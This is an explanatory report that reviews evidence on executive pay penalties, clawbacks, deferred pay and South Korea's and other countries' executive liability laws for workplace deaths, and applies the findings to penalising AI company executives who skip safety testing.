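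Describing a pay difference as a penalty can also make people less honest. In an experiment by the accounting researcher Nichol, 99 business students took a difficult multiple-choice test and reported their own scores. They earned $15 for a high score and $10 otherwise, but half heard the difference described as a bonus and half as a penalty. The penalty group misreported more. CPA Practice Advisor reports that these students also felt more entitled to the full $15, scoring about 3.4 on a six-point scale compared with 2.9 for the bonus group. Both groups spent about the same time on the test, so the threat of a deduction seems to have increased cheating but not effort.

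The loss frame increased output in Uganda, while Nichol's students could avoid the loss by lying. Executives at an AI company have some ability to respond in either way, by spending more on testing or by influencing the test report.

In one behavioural experiment, however, people subject to a clawback reported more honestly than people who weren't. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Pyzoha's result, because a clawback can discourage someone from making a false report and still make them reluctant to correct an earlier one. Malus may cause less resentment than clawback because the executive has never held the money, but she may feel entitled to a deferred bonus long before she receives it.

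### When a small fine becomes a price

In the late 1990s the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled over the following weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

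*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and with the fine they came to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy. Another is that parents hadn't known how the centre would respond if they were often late, and they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels.

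The study is much better known than its size justifies. It covered ten centres in one city and tried only one level of fine, so it can't show how large a fine has to be before it works. Small penalties don't always backfire. In the Bank of England's experiment, the threat of losing a few pounds made people more cautious. But a bad investment in that experiment harmed only an imaginary bank, so the volunteers felt no guilt that a penalty could replace.

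Executives at AI companies may already hesitate to skip a safety test because they would feel ashamed, or because they don't know what the board would do. A contract that sets the penalty at the loss of an $8 million bonus removes some of that uncertainty. If skipping the test to release early is worth $20 million to an executive, she may reasonably decide to accept the penalty. The contract should therefore state that the board can still dismiss her and report the violation to a regulator after she loses the bonus.

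### Small stakes, short delays and common failures

The volunteers in the Bank's first experiment earned about £19 on average, including £10 for turning up, and Pyzoha's executives had no money at stake. Using small or hypothetical payments may not matter much when studying choices about risk. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022) gave four standard risk tasks to students, private investors and professional investors, and found no significant difference between people paid according to their choices and people who weren't. But they didn't test stakes of millions of dollars, or honesty. An executive filling in a researcher's questionnaire can look honest without losing any money, so Pyzoha may have underestimated how hard people fight for $2 million of their own.

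Timing is a bigger problem. The "following year" in the Bank's experiment passed within a single session, while an AI executive might wait four years to find out whether she keeps her bonus. The volunteers also knew the chance of failure in advance, whereas nobody can tell an executive how likely a violation is to be discovered. Both differences probably make the penalty more effective in the laboratory than in practice.

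None of these experiments involves a rare catastrophe. Even the safer asset in the table failed one time in twenty, often enough for malus to reduce its average bonus noticeably. Suppose an early release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the executive loses her $8 million bonus only if the disaster happens. Her expected loss is $800. The board could instead penalise her for skipping the tests, but it would then depend on somebody in the company being willing to report it.

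## Studies of companies that defer or claw back pay

Real companies can put millions of dollars of an executive's pay at risk for years, which no laboratory experiment can afford to do. But until recently most boards chose whether to adopt a clawback, so it is hard to tell whether clawbacks caused the changes that followed. Nearly all the studies cover US companies, and they mainly measure financial outcomes, such as corrected accounts, share-price swings and the risk of bankruptcy. Most find that companies with clawbacks or large deferred pensions correct their accounts less often or take less risk. However, some companies that adopted clawbacks also cut spending on research and overheads, the categories that include an AI company's safety budget.

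### Fewer restatements after voluntary clawbacks

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, followed 2,183 US companies outside the financial sector from 2000 to 2009. By the end of that period, 343 of them had adopted a clawback policy. These adopters eventually restated their accounts for 11.9% of the years before adoption and 1.3% of the years after it.

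Some of that drop could have come from changes that affected every company, so the researchers subtracted the change in the restatement rate at non-adopters over the same years. After adjusting for size, profitability and similar differences, they estimated that adopting a clawback cut the chance of a restatement by about 8 percentage points. When they paired 254 adopters with similar non-adopters, the estimate was 6 points.

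Misstatements took about 15 months on average to come to light, so recent accounts can also look cleaner than they are. The result held when the researchers dropped the final year. In *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013) also found that companies had fewer misstatements after voluntarily adopting clawbacks, and that investors treated their reported profits as more informative.

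The main difficulty is that companies may adopt clawbacks because they are already careful. A company that trusts its accounts risks little by promising to recover pay if they turn out to be wrong. If this fully explained the results, adopters should have made fewer errors than other companies before adoption. But they were slightly more likely to restate their accounts, and in the paired comparison the two groups did not differ significantly.

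That is decent evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but a company can also become more careful for other reasons at the same time as it adopts a clawback. After an embarrassing restatement, a board might replace the finance chief, hire better accountants and write a clawback policy in the same year. In a comparison with other companies, the clawback's apparent effect would then include the effects of the other two changes. Companies that had restated before were more likely to adopt clawbacks. *Valuation Consequences of Clawback Provisions* (Iskandar-Datta and Jia, 2013) found that share prices rose on adoption, most of all at companies with earlier restatements. Investors may have valued the clawback itself or seen it as a sign of a wider clean-up.

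Selection also limits how far the results apply to founders. Managers and directors owned 11.8% of the shares at the average adopter and 17.6% at other companies. According to *Clawback provision adoption, corporate governance, and investment decisions*, companies are less likely to adopt clawbacks when their managers are entrenched (hard for shareholders to remove). An AI company whose founder controls the board is therefore unlike most of the companies in these studies.

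Executives may also have admitted fewer errors rather than made fewer, as Pyzoha's experiment suggests. Diane Denis, who discussed the 2012 study at an academic conference, raised this possibility and added that auditors might look less hard for errors. After companies adopted clawbacks, their auditors charged lower fees and finished sooner. Chan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that auditors saw less risk, but auditors who do less work will also find fewer mistakes.

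Fewer reported incidents at an AI company with a safety clawback would leave the same doubt, unless outsiders also counted them.

### Spending cuts in place of accounting tricks

An executive who needs a higher profit this year can change an accounting estimate, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or cancel some research or advertising. A doctored estimate can lead to a restatement and trigger a clawback. Cancelling research is legal, and the accounts will report the higher profit correctly.

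Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption*, tested whether clawbacks lead executives to replace accounting tricks with spending cuts. They matched 236 companies that adopted clawbacks with 236 similar companies that had none, using data from 2000 to 2009. Among companies whose accounting estimates were inflating profits, that inflation fell at adopters by about 2% of assets compared with non-adopters. But adopters' spending on research, advertising and overheads also fell, by about 2.4% of assets, or $240 million a year at a company with $10 billion of assets.

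About 58% of the adopters made this switch, compared with 30% of the other companies. Total profit manipulation didn't fall and may have risen slightly, though the increase was just short of statistical significance. Companies that cut spending had higher profits and share prices at first, but the gains disappeared after three years.

The researchers estimated each company's normal spending from its sales and industry and treated any shortfall as manipulation, without observing anyone deciding to cut a budget. About three-quarters of the adoptions happened from 2007 to 2009, when a recession gave many companies honest reasons to spend less. Comparing similar companies in the same years removes much of this problem, though adopters could still have differed from the companies they were compared with in ways the data don't show.

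Even so, the finding is worrying for safety budgets. Salaries for people who test AI models, the computing time they use and outside reviewers' fees all reduce this year's profit. This spending mostly serves to prevent accidents, so cutting it may have no visible effect for years.

Suppose a chief executive is $30 million short of the profit target for her $1 million bonus. She might record $30 million of next year's revenue early, but if a clawback deterred her, she could cancel $30 million of safety testing instead. The accounts would be correct, so neither Rule 10D-1 nor section 304 would apply, and she would keep the bonus. A clawback that covers only accounting could therefore make an AI company less safe.

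The switch to spending cuts was concentrated in companies with high growth prospects and in companies whose shareholders traded frequently. Frontier developers have high growth prospects. Private ones don't have to meet stock analysts' quarterly forecasts, but an investor's revenue target or a rival's release date can create similar pressure.

A clawback with a safety trigger would protect some of this spending. If the chief executive lost her shares for releasing a model without the tests in the company's published framework, she would have a reason to fund those tests. She could still neglect work outside the framework, or remove expensive tests from its next edition. A board could make this harder by setting a minimum safety budget and requiring an independent committee to approve any cut to it.

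Some evidence also suggests that clawbacks can encourage work with no immediate profit. *Executive Compensation Clawbacks and Corporate Climate Engagement* covers listed US companies from 1996 to 2017 and scores them on four activities: appointing a sustainability executive, reporting emissions to a disclosure project, lobbying on climate and joining a pro-climate coalition. Companies with clawbacks scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher than those without, a small difference. The proposed explanation is that executives who could lose pay become more attentive to many kinds of risk.

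The researchers dealt with selection by using executives' earlier experience of clawbacks at other companies to predict which companies would adopt one. This works only if that experience affects climate activity solely through the clawback, but an executive from a well-run company might bring both practices along. The four climate activities also cost little compared with a research budget, and a company can do them all without reducing its emissions. An AI company could likewise appoint a chief safety officer and publish a safety framework while cutting the number of people who test its models.

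### Clawbacks and the risks companies take

Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, found that share prices fluctuated less at companies with clawbacks. All three of their statistical methods, two of them designed to deal with selection, gave results in the same direction. Companies with clawbacks invested and borrowed more conservatively, which seems to explain much of the effect. An executive whose bonus depends on lasting results has a reason to prefer projects that are less likely to fail.

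Zhang's *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior* found a similar pattern among 228 financial companies from 2007 to 2012. Profits and share prices became less volatile after companies adopted clawbacks, mainly at banks and brokers. This is weaker evidence than the study by Babenko and colleagues, because many financial companies became less volatile after the panic of 2008 regardless of their pay policies, and regulators were forcing banks to hold more capital.

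A steadier share price doesn't necessarily mean a safer product. Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster. The company's share price could stay steady for decades despite that danger, and risk measured from share prices would look low. Conservative investment could help if it meant slower releases of dangerous models, but it could also mean cancelling safety research with an uncertain payoff, as the study of spending cuts suggests.

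### Inside debt and default

The effect of inside debt, such as a pension a company owes its chief executive, depends on how much of its stock she also owns. Suppose a company has $10 billion of assets and owes $8 billion, which leaves $2 billion for shareholders. It is considering a project that is equally likely to add $3 billion or lose $4 billion.

| | Before the project | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average result |
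|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $2 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $2.5 billion |
| Creditors | $8 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion |

The project loses $500 million on average, but shareholders still gain because creditors bear half of the loss if it fails. If the chief executive owns $20 million of shares, she gains $5 million on them on average. The company also owes her a pension, which makes her a creditor, and the project reduces the pension's average value by one-eighth. If her pension were worth $8 million, she would lose $1 million of it on average and still support the project. She would oppose it only if her pension were worth more than $40 million, twice the value of her shares.

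Sundaram and Yermack (2007), in *Pay Me Later*, studied the pensions of chief executives at 237 large US companies. Chief executives whose pensions were large relative to their shares ran their companies more conservatively. Age may explain some of this, because pensions grow as executives approach retirement and older people may be more cautious anyway.

In 2007, US companies had to publish much fuller figures for executives' pensions and deferred pay. Wei and Yermack (2011), in *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives*, found that when a company disclosed large amounts, its bonds rose in price and its shares fell. Investors apparently expected these executives to take fewer risks. The fall in share prices suggests why a board that answers to shareholders might not want to pay its executives this way.

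*Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) examined 371 US bank holding companies. It measured the ratio of each chief executive's pension and deferred pay to their shares in 2006, before the banking crisis. Banks with higher ratios had a lower risk of default and performed better during the crisis.

The pay figures predate the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused the difference in pay. But a cautious bank may have chosen both a cautious chief executive and a generous pension. The result fits the theory well, but it doesn't show that giving a reckless chief executive a bigger pension would have saved her bank.

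Compulsory deferral avoids some of this problem because the regulator makes the choice. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied the British pay code that followed the crisis and required banks to defer part of senior staff's bonuses. Under the code, banks contributed less to systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one bank spreads to others. More of their chief executives also left voluntarily. Deferral was only one part of the code, and regulators were tightening other banking rules in the same years, so the effect of deferral is hard to isolate.

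These studies suggest that pensions and deferred pay can make a salaried executive more careful about bankrupting her company. For a founder, the amount owed would have to be absurdly large. If the company in the example belonged largely to a founder with $2 billion of shares, it would have to owe her more than $4 billion before she opposed the project. She would also lose none of this inside debt after a safety violation that the company could easily survive.

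### Evidence from compulsory clawbacks

Rule 10D-1 has required nearly every US-listed company to have a clawback policy since December 2023. This helps with the selection problem, because companies that had avoided clawbacks had to adopt them too. According to University at Buffalo (2025), Dambra, Schonberger and their co-authors compared companies that the rule forced to adopt a policy with companies that already had one. The newly covered companies invested in stronger reporting systems and didn't raise chief executives' pay to make up for the new risk.

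University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper on the SEC's clawback rule. The finding on pay is encouraging, because boards could easily have cancelled out the penalty with higher salaries. Share prices at affected companies rose by about 1% to 2% around the SEC's main announcements, though other news on those days could account for part of the rise. The paper uses data from 2019 to 2024, so it covers only about a year of the rule in force.

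The new rule was also stricter for the comparison group, companies that already had a clawback, because their voluntary policies had usually required misconduct. Many large companies now go further than the rule requires. *Clawback Provisions that Go Beyond SEC Requirements are Prevalent Among Large-Cap Companies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) describes a survey in which 64% of companies could recover pay after fraud or misconduct even without a restatement, and 67% could recover more kinds of pay than the rule requires, such as shares that vest over time. Boards can usually decide whether to use these wider powers.

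Dambra and his co-authors tracked accounting staff, audit costs, reporting speed, executive pay and analyst coverage. None of these would reveal a cut in research spending, so the study doesn't show whether compulsory clawbacks cause the same substitution as voluntary ones. But it suggests that companies will hire people to prevent a particular failure when executives' pay depends on avoiding it. A safety clawback might lead an AI company to hire more testers.

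### How often companies recover the money

Before the new rule, companies almost never used their clawback policies. Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson (2020), in *Where are the Clawbacks?*, searched company filings for recoveries after 6,736 restatements between 2004 and 2019, about 500 of which involved alleged misconduct. They found only 15 cases in which a company had recovered pay, and another 24 in which the SEC had acted.

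Even if all 39 recoveries followed alleged misconduct, an executive would have faced only about an 8% chance of losing pay after such a restatement. By Becker's formula, the penalty would have to be nearly 13 times her gain to deter her, even without counting misconduct that never came to light.

Companies might have punished executives in less visible ways. Christensen and colleagues found that clawbacks were less likely when the chief executive or finance chief had been dismissed, so some boards may have considered dismissal enough punishment. They also checked for "silent clawbacks", in which a board quietly reduces later pay, but total pay for chief executives and finance chiefs didn't seem to change after a restatement with alleged misconduct.

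These numbers make the earlier fall in restatements harder to explain. Executives may have feared a penalty that boards seldom imposed, in which case the effect could fade as they learn how small the risk is. Or the clawbacks may have done little, and the companies were improving for other reasons. Deterrence alone can't explain why clawbacks were rare, because most companies that had both a clawback policy and a restatement with alleged misconduct recovered nothing.

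Rule 10D-1 takes most of the decision away from the board, but recoveries are still uncommon. *Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) reports the figures in the table, which the newsletter writer Olga Usvyatsky compiled.

| First half of | Companies that reported correcting an error | Companies that checked whether executives owed money | Companies that recovered pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 206 | 29 | 2 |
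| 2025 | 169 | 70 | 6 |
| 2026 | 142 | 57 | 4 |

Many corrections have no effect on a bonus, which explains part of the gap. Others fall outside the rule, for example when a company fixes an old error in the current year's accounts instead of reissuing the old ones. How a company classifies a mistake can therefore decide whether anyone has to pay. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2025) describes a count in which 16 of 22 companies that corrected errors did not indicate that they had checked whether executives owed money.

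The pay consultant Mark Borges separately counted all the results that companies had disclosed by August 2026. Of the 118 companies that reported the outcome of a check, 19 found that executives owed money, according to *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026). Only two of the 19 waived repayment, one because it said recovery was impracticable and the other because it couldn't contact its former executives. Once a company has found that executives owe money, a compulsory rule seems to make recovery much more likely than the old voluntary policies did.

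The amounts are small, though. Companies had recovered $9.8 million in total, with a median of $193,000. The department store chain Macy's recovered $600,000 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years. The largest recovery was $3.8 million, or 0.19% of the hypothetical founder's $2 billion shareholding. A finance chief who lives mainly on her salary would have much more reason than the founder to fear losing even the median amount.

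## Studies of personal liability laws and workplace safety

Clawback studies mostly measure effects on company accounts and share prices. Laws that punish executives when workers die are meant to prevent physical harm, so evidence about them is more relevant to AI safety. South Korea has one of the strictest such laws. Since January 2022, a chief executive there can go to prison if their neglect of safety leads to a worker's death. Deaths fell only slightly in the law's first four years, while courts suspended almost all the prison sentences. Deaths then dropped by a fifth in 2026, after the government stepped up inspections.

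### What the Korean law requires

In 2018 a conveyor belt killed Kim Yong-gyun, a 24-year-old contract worker at a power station. Courts acquitted the power company and its president. According to *유족과 합의하면 모든 게 바뀐다... 제대로 책임 물으려면* (2026), an opinion piece in the Korean online newspaper 오마이뉴스, the courts held that the company did not direct the contractor's workers and that the president had no specific duty to make the equipment safe. The Serious Accidents Punishment Act was meant to close that gap.

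KLRI's official English translation of the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) sets out the duties of the "responsible managing officer", normally the chief executive. This officer must set up a safety management system with enough staff and money to prevent accidents, stop past accidents from recurring, obey government safety orders and see that the company follows other safety laws. The officer must also protect contractors' workers wherever the company actually controls the site or equipment. Under a government decree, the company must give staff a way to report hazards and must stop the affected work until it has dealt with them, according to The Legal 500's *SAPA Regulations to Apply against Small-sized Businesses*.

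If a breach of these duties leads to a death, the executive faces at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), or both. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won unless it supervised her with due care. For serious injuries, the executive faces up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won.

The law punishes a breach only after someone has died or several people have been seriously hurt, so an executive who ignores every duty for ten years commits no offence if no such harm occurs. A similar law for AI would do little about a company that skips its safety tests but releases a model that turns out to be harmless.

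### Whether deaths fell

The law took effect in stages, which gives researchers a way to separate its effect from everything else that was changing.

| Size of business | 2022 and 2023 | From 27 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more employees | Covered | Covered |
| 5 to 49 employees | Not covered | Covered |
| Fewer than 5 employees | Exempt | Exempt |

(For construction, the dividing line in the first stage was a project cost of 5 billion won.)

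As in the clawback studies, researchers can subtract the change at businesses the law doesn't cover from the change at those it does. If the death rate fell by 10% at large businesses in the first two years and by 4% at small ones, they would attribute only the difference of 6 percentage points to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that death rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

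Park, Woo and Lee analyzed national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023 and found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. Rates of occupational disease fell significantly in construction, but this may be a chance result among many comparisons, because a law that prevents accidents should affect injuries at least as quickly as diseases.

The study could have missed a real effect for several reasons. Small firms knew that the law would reach them in 2024 and may have prepared early. Large builders that feared prosecution also had to protect their small subcontractors' workers. Both would have made the comparison group safer and hidden some of the law's benefit. The line between covered and exempt workplaces was also unclear. In January 2026, the Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) rejected a company's argument that the law didn't apply to its factory because fewer than 50 people worked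 there.

Deaths are also too rare for a precise estimate of the law's effect. About 500 people died at large workplaces in 2022 and 2023, and about 740 at small ones. By a rough calculation, the law would have had to cut deaths at large workplaces by about 15% for its effect to be confidently distinguished from chance.

Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026) gives average deaths at small workplaces before and after the 2024 extension. Subtracting these from the national totals gives the figures for large workplaces.

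| Size of workplace | Average deaths a year, 2022–2023 | Average deaths a year, 2024–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 employees | 371 | 345 | −7% |
| 50 or more employees | 250 | 252 | +1% |

The difference is in the direction supporters of the law would hope for, but chance alone would produce one this large about a third of the time. Herald Business describes the smaller group as workplaces with five to 49 employees, but the group seems to include the exempt workplaces with fewer than five. The newspaper's figure of 59 deaths in the first quarter of 2026 matches the total for all workplaces with fewer than 50 employees in The Korea Herald's *Workplace deaths hit record low in Q1, driven by small businesses* (2026).

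Workplaces exempt from the law should make a good comparison group. Their deaths rose from 88 in 2024 to 116 in 2025, which might suggest that the law was protecting workers elsewhere. But in the first half of 2026 their deaths fell by 23.9% (Jeong, 2026, *Workplace deaths hit record low in first half of year*). By subtraction, deaths at workplaces with five to 49 employees fell by only about 10%. The law can't easily explain why the smallest firms improved most, since it doesn't apply to them.

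The longer trend is also evidence against a large effect. Kang (2022) reports in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* that the rate of fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, before the law existed. The number of deaths fell by about 2.7% a year over that period and by about 2% a year from 2022 to 2025, from 644 to 605, though the two series count accidents differently. Kim (2024) reports that when deaths dropped to 598 in 2023, the government declined to credit the law.

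From January to September 2026, 366 workers died, compared with 457 in the same months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026). The fall was similar at large and small workplaces. The maximum penalties for executives had not changed, but the labour ministry had expanded its inspections from the second half of 2025. The ministry credits these inspections for much of the improvement, though it has an interest in doing so. A slowdown in building could also explain some of the fall, since deaths dropped by 28.6% in construction but rose in manufacturing.

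### How often executives go to prison

In August 2025, the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, reviewed all 1,252 cases under the law. Of these, 73% were still unresolved, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. Courts had acquitted 10.7% of defendants, more than three times the rate in ordinary criminal cases, and suspended 85.7% of the prison sentences. The service found no clear fall in deaths except at workplaces with five to 49 employees, which the law had covered for only part of the period.

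The labour ministry publishes the names of workplaces once a conviction is final. Of the 46 executives whose cases were final by the end of 2025, two went to prison, according to 아시아투데이's *중대재해 확정판결 22곳 공표…경영책임자 실형은 1명뿐* (2026). Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that another 39 executives and managers had final convictions in the first half of 2026 and that one of them went to prison, bringing the total to three out of 85.

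A suspended sentence still means a criminal record, years of legal trouble and a real risk of prison after another death. But the fines are small for a large business. Companies paid an average of 110 million won, or about $77,000. The largest fine, 2 billion won, was about 1.3% of annual revenue for the shipbuilder Samkang S&C, which received it after its third fatal accident in a year. The maximum personal fine of 1 billion won would be less than 0.04% of the wealth of the founder with $2 billion of shares, but it could force the owner of a small factory to give up their house.

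Korea has not really tested whether the threat of prison makes executives careful. Until recently, courts almost never carried out that threat, and Becker's theory predicts that a severe penalty will do little when it is so unlikely. But prosecutors indicted 185 people in 2025, up from 12 in 2022, and in September 2025 a court sentenced one chief executive to 15 years in prison. The fall in deaths in 2026 could be partly a delayed response to those cases, but it would be hard to separate from the effect of the inspections.

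### The Aricell fire

That 15-year sentence went to Park Soon-kwan, chief executive of the battery maker Aricell, after a fire at its factory killed 23 people in June 2024. A labour broker had illegally supplied 20 of them. An appeals court cut his sentence to four years in April 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Aricell CEO’s sentence cut to 4 years in deadly fire case*. The Supreme Court upheld the shorter term in October.

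The appeals court overturned some of the charges but also gave weight to Aricell's compensation agreements with the victims' families. According to 오마이뉴스, before the company would pay, it required families to sign a statement that they didn't want its chief executive punished. If that is right, the company's money bought him a shorter sentence. A ban on indemnification wouldn't prevent this, because a company has to compensate victims anyway. Draft sentencing guidelines from September 2026 would make such settlements a strong reason for leniency.

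Park argued that he was chief executive in name only and that his son ran the business. In response, the Supreme Court set out its first general test of who is responsible, as *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026) describes. The responsible person is whoever has the final say over the organisation, its staff and its budget, regardless of title. That person can pass the duty to a head of safety only if the head of safety has real authority over safety spending and staff, and they remain liable for anything the head of safety can't decide alone.

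In February 2026 a district court acquitted the chairman of the Sampyo group over a quarry collapse that killed three workers. The court accepted that he had decided to raise production and had ordered digging beneath the pile that collapsed, but he wasn't the chief executive of the subsidiary that ran the quarry. A founder who holds no office in an AI company but controls it through a parent company could escape liability in the same way, though the Supreme Court's test should make that defence harder.

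Aricell also had written rules for assessing risks, but the court found them inadequate because they ignored the danger of lithium explosions. The company hadn't carried out an assessment since 2023, and one of its batteries had caught fire two days before the disaster. The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported that companies were preparing paperwork to shield their bosses when the law was new. The ruling means that generic paperwork is no longer a defence, so an AI company couldn't rely on a safety framework that omitted its model's most dangerous capability.

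A more detailed rule worked worse in the same case. Of the 23 victims, 21 were on the second floor, where partitions and a temporary wall stood between them and the exit. The trial court convicted Park's son of failing to provide an emergency exit there. The Korea Times' *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (2026) reports that the appeals court acquitted him on that charge because the regulation required an exit for each building, not for each floor.

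Safety law can give detailed instructions ("rule-based" regulation) or impose a general duty to control risk ("goal-based" regulation). *한국 산업안전보건체계 개편을 위한 정책보고서* (전, 이 and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for Korea. Detailed rules specify exactly what an executive must do but miss dangers their drafters didn't foresee. General duties cover those dangers but leave executives less sure what will satisfy a court, which may be one reason for the high acquittal rate. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to attach automatic pay penalties to a few specific rules, such as reporting an incident on time, and to let a court or regulator apply the general duty after a serious failure.

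### Personal duties in other countries

Other laws put a similar duty on executives but differ in what the state must prove.

| Law | What the state must prove about the individual | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act | She breached a safety management duty, and someone died | Prison for a year or more, a fine of 1 billion won, or both |
| Queensland's industrial manslaughter law | Her negligence caused a worker's death | 20 years in prison |
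| Britain's health and safety law | The company broke the law with her consent or connivance, or through her neglect | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| UK Senior Managers Regime (finance) | Her firm broke a rule in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it | An unlimited fine and a ban from the industry |
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine (food and drugs) | She had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and didn't | One year in prison for a first offence without intent |

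The Australian Capital Territory created Australia's first industrial manslaughter offence in 2004. Queensland followed in 2017, and by the end of 2024 every state and territory had one. The staggered dates would allow a comparison like the Korean one, but the Capital Territory often has fewer than five workplace deaths a year, so even a very effective law might not noticeably change its figures. Workplace deaths were also falling across Australia before most of these laws existed.

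The early cases involved small firms. Brisbane Auto Recycling was the first company convicted under Queensland's industrial manslaughter law, and was fined A$3 million after a forklift killed a worker in 2019. Its two directors received suspended sentences for the separate offence of reckless conduct. In 2022 Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small electrical repair business, became the first individual imprisoned under the law, after a generator fell from his forklift and killed a friend who was helping him.

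Prosecutors can easily link the owner of a small workshop to a death if he was driving the forklift that caused it. At a company with thousands of employees, they have to trace the failure through several layers of management. Frontier developers resemble the large company, so a negligence offence might be easier to prove against their engineers than against their chief executives. Korea's law partly avoids this problem by making the chief executive legally responsible for the management system itself.

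Britain has long been able to prosecute directors individually, and since 2009 courts have been able to imprison them for most health and safety offences. The law firm Clyde & Co found that the number of directors and managers prosecuted rose from 15 in the year to March 2015 to 46 the next year. Deaths at work stayed at roughly 140 a year. One unusual year is weak evidence, but it shows no sign that the increase in prosecutions had a large effect on deaths.

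Korea's lawmakers borrowed partly from Britain's corporate manslaughter law, according to 민주노동연구원 (2025), a research institute run by a Korean trade union federation. The British law took effect in 2008 and punishes only organisations. In 2023, Britain's workplace death rate was 0.04 per 10,000 workers, about a tenth of Korea's 0.39. This shows that a country can make work much safer while imprisoning very few executives. It doesn't show that prosecuting them is useless, because Britain also has less heavy industry and an older system of inspection.

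### Inspections, publicity and fines

The best evidence that enforcement prevents injuries comes from inspections of companies, not penalties for executives. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces in California that the state's safety agency had selected for inspection at random. Compared with similar uninspected workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. Random selection makes this evidence much stronger than any from Korea.

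Larger fines have a weaker record. The US mine safety regulator raised its penalties in April 2007, but mine operators didn't change their behaviour at the inspection rates then in force. The fines may still have been too low. Operators may also have treated them as the price of a violation, as the parents at the Haifa day-care centres did.

Expectations about enforcement probably also matter. Among listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013, workplace deaths per employee were two to three times higher at those where a top executive had once held senior government office. These executives may have expected officials to protect them, but politically connected firms could also be worse run or in more dangerous businesses.

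Publicity can increase the effect of a small number of inspections. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied press releases that the US workplace safety agency issued about companies with large fines. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry committed far fewer violations. He estimated that the agency would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The readers of these press releases hadn't broken any rules themselves, so the effect came from reminding them of the threat. Korea's published list of convicted companies could work in a similar way, but the names appear only after the last appeal, often years after the accident.

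For AI, this suggests funding inspectors before raising the maximum penalty. An inspector can check whether a company ran its promised tests even if nothing has gone wrong. But inspecting an AI company is harder than checking a factory for missing guard rails, because experts still disagree about which tests would reveal a dangerous model.

### Executives' pay and injuries

A few studies link injuries to the financial pressures on executives. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at US workplaces with the profits their parent companies reported. Companies that just met or barely beat stock analysts' forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. They had also given employees more work and cut discretionary spending by unusual amounts.

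A chief executive who is slightly short of a forecast can close the gap by postponing maintenance and speeding up the production line, which could explain this pattern. It resembles the budget cuts that followed some voluntary clawbacks, except that here workers are injured. The study didn't assign profit pressure at random, so the companies most likely to push their workers too hard may also be the ones that manage their forecasts most closely.

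Stock options may encourage carelessness about customers too. The holder of an option gains if the share price rises, but can't lose more than the option is worth if it falls. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options had more product safety problems, measured by recalls. The link was weaker for founders. One explanation is that pay affects founders' decisions less because they are attached to the company or already own shares in it.

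If so, a board can influence a hired chief executive by replacing her options with pay she could lose, but the same change would influence a founder less. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. A link between options and recalls could therefore understate or overstate the danger.

A study by Kyunghyun Kim's team at Keimyung University suggests that the Korean law's compliance costs may have discouraged companies from investing in environmental and social projects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes*. Some of those projects are little more than publicity, so moving the money to safety wouldn't necessarily be a loss.

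### Bonuses for low injury counts

Managers who are paid more when fewer injuries are recorded can earn the bonus either by preventing injuries or by leaving some out of the records.

Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed workers at three industrial plants. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, yet 30% said such a problem had made them miss work or do lighter duties. Managers described their efforts to win company rewards for low injury rates, and workers said they feared reprisals. The study shows that an official count can be almost useless as a measure of safety, but it had no comparison plants without rewards, so it can't show how much of the gap the rewards caused.

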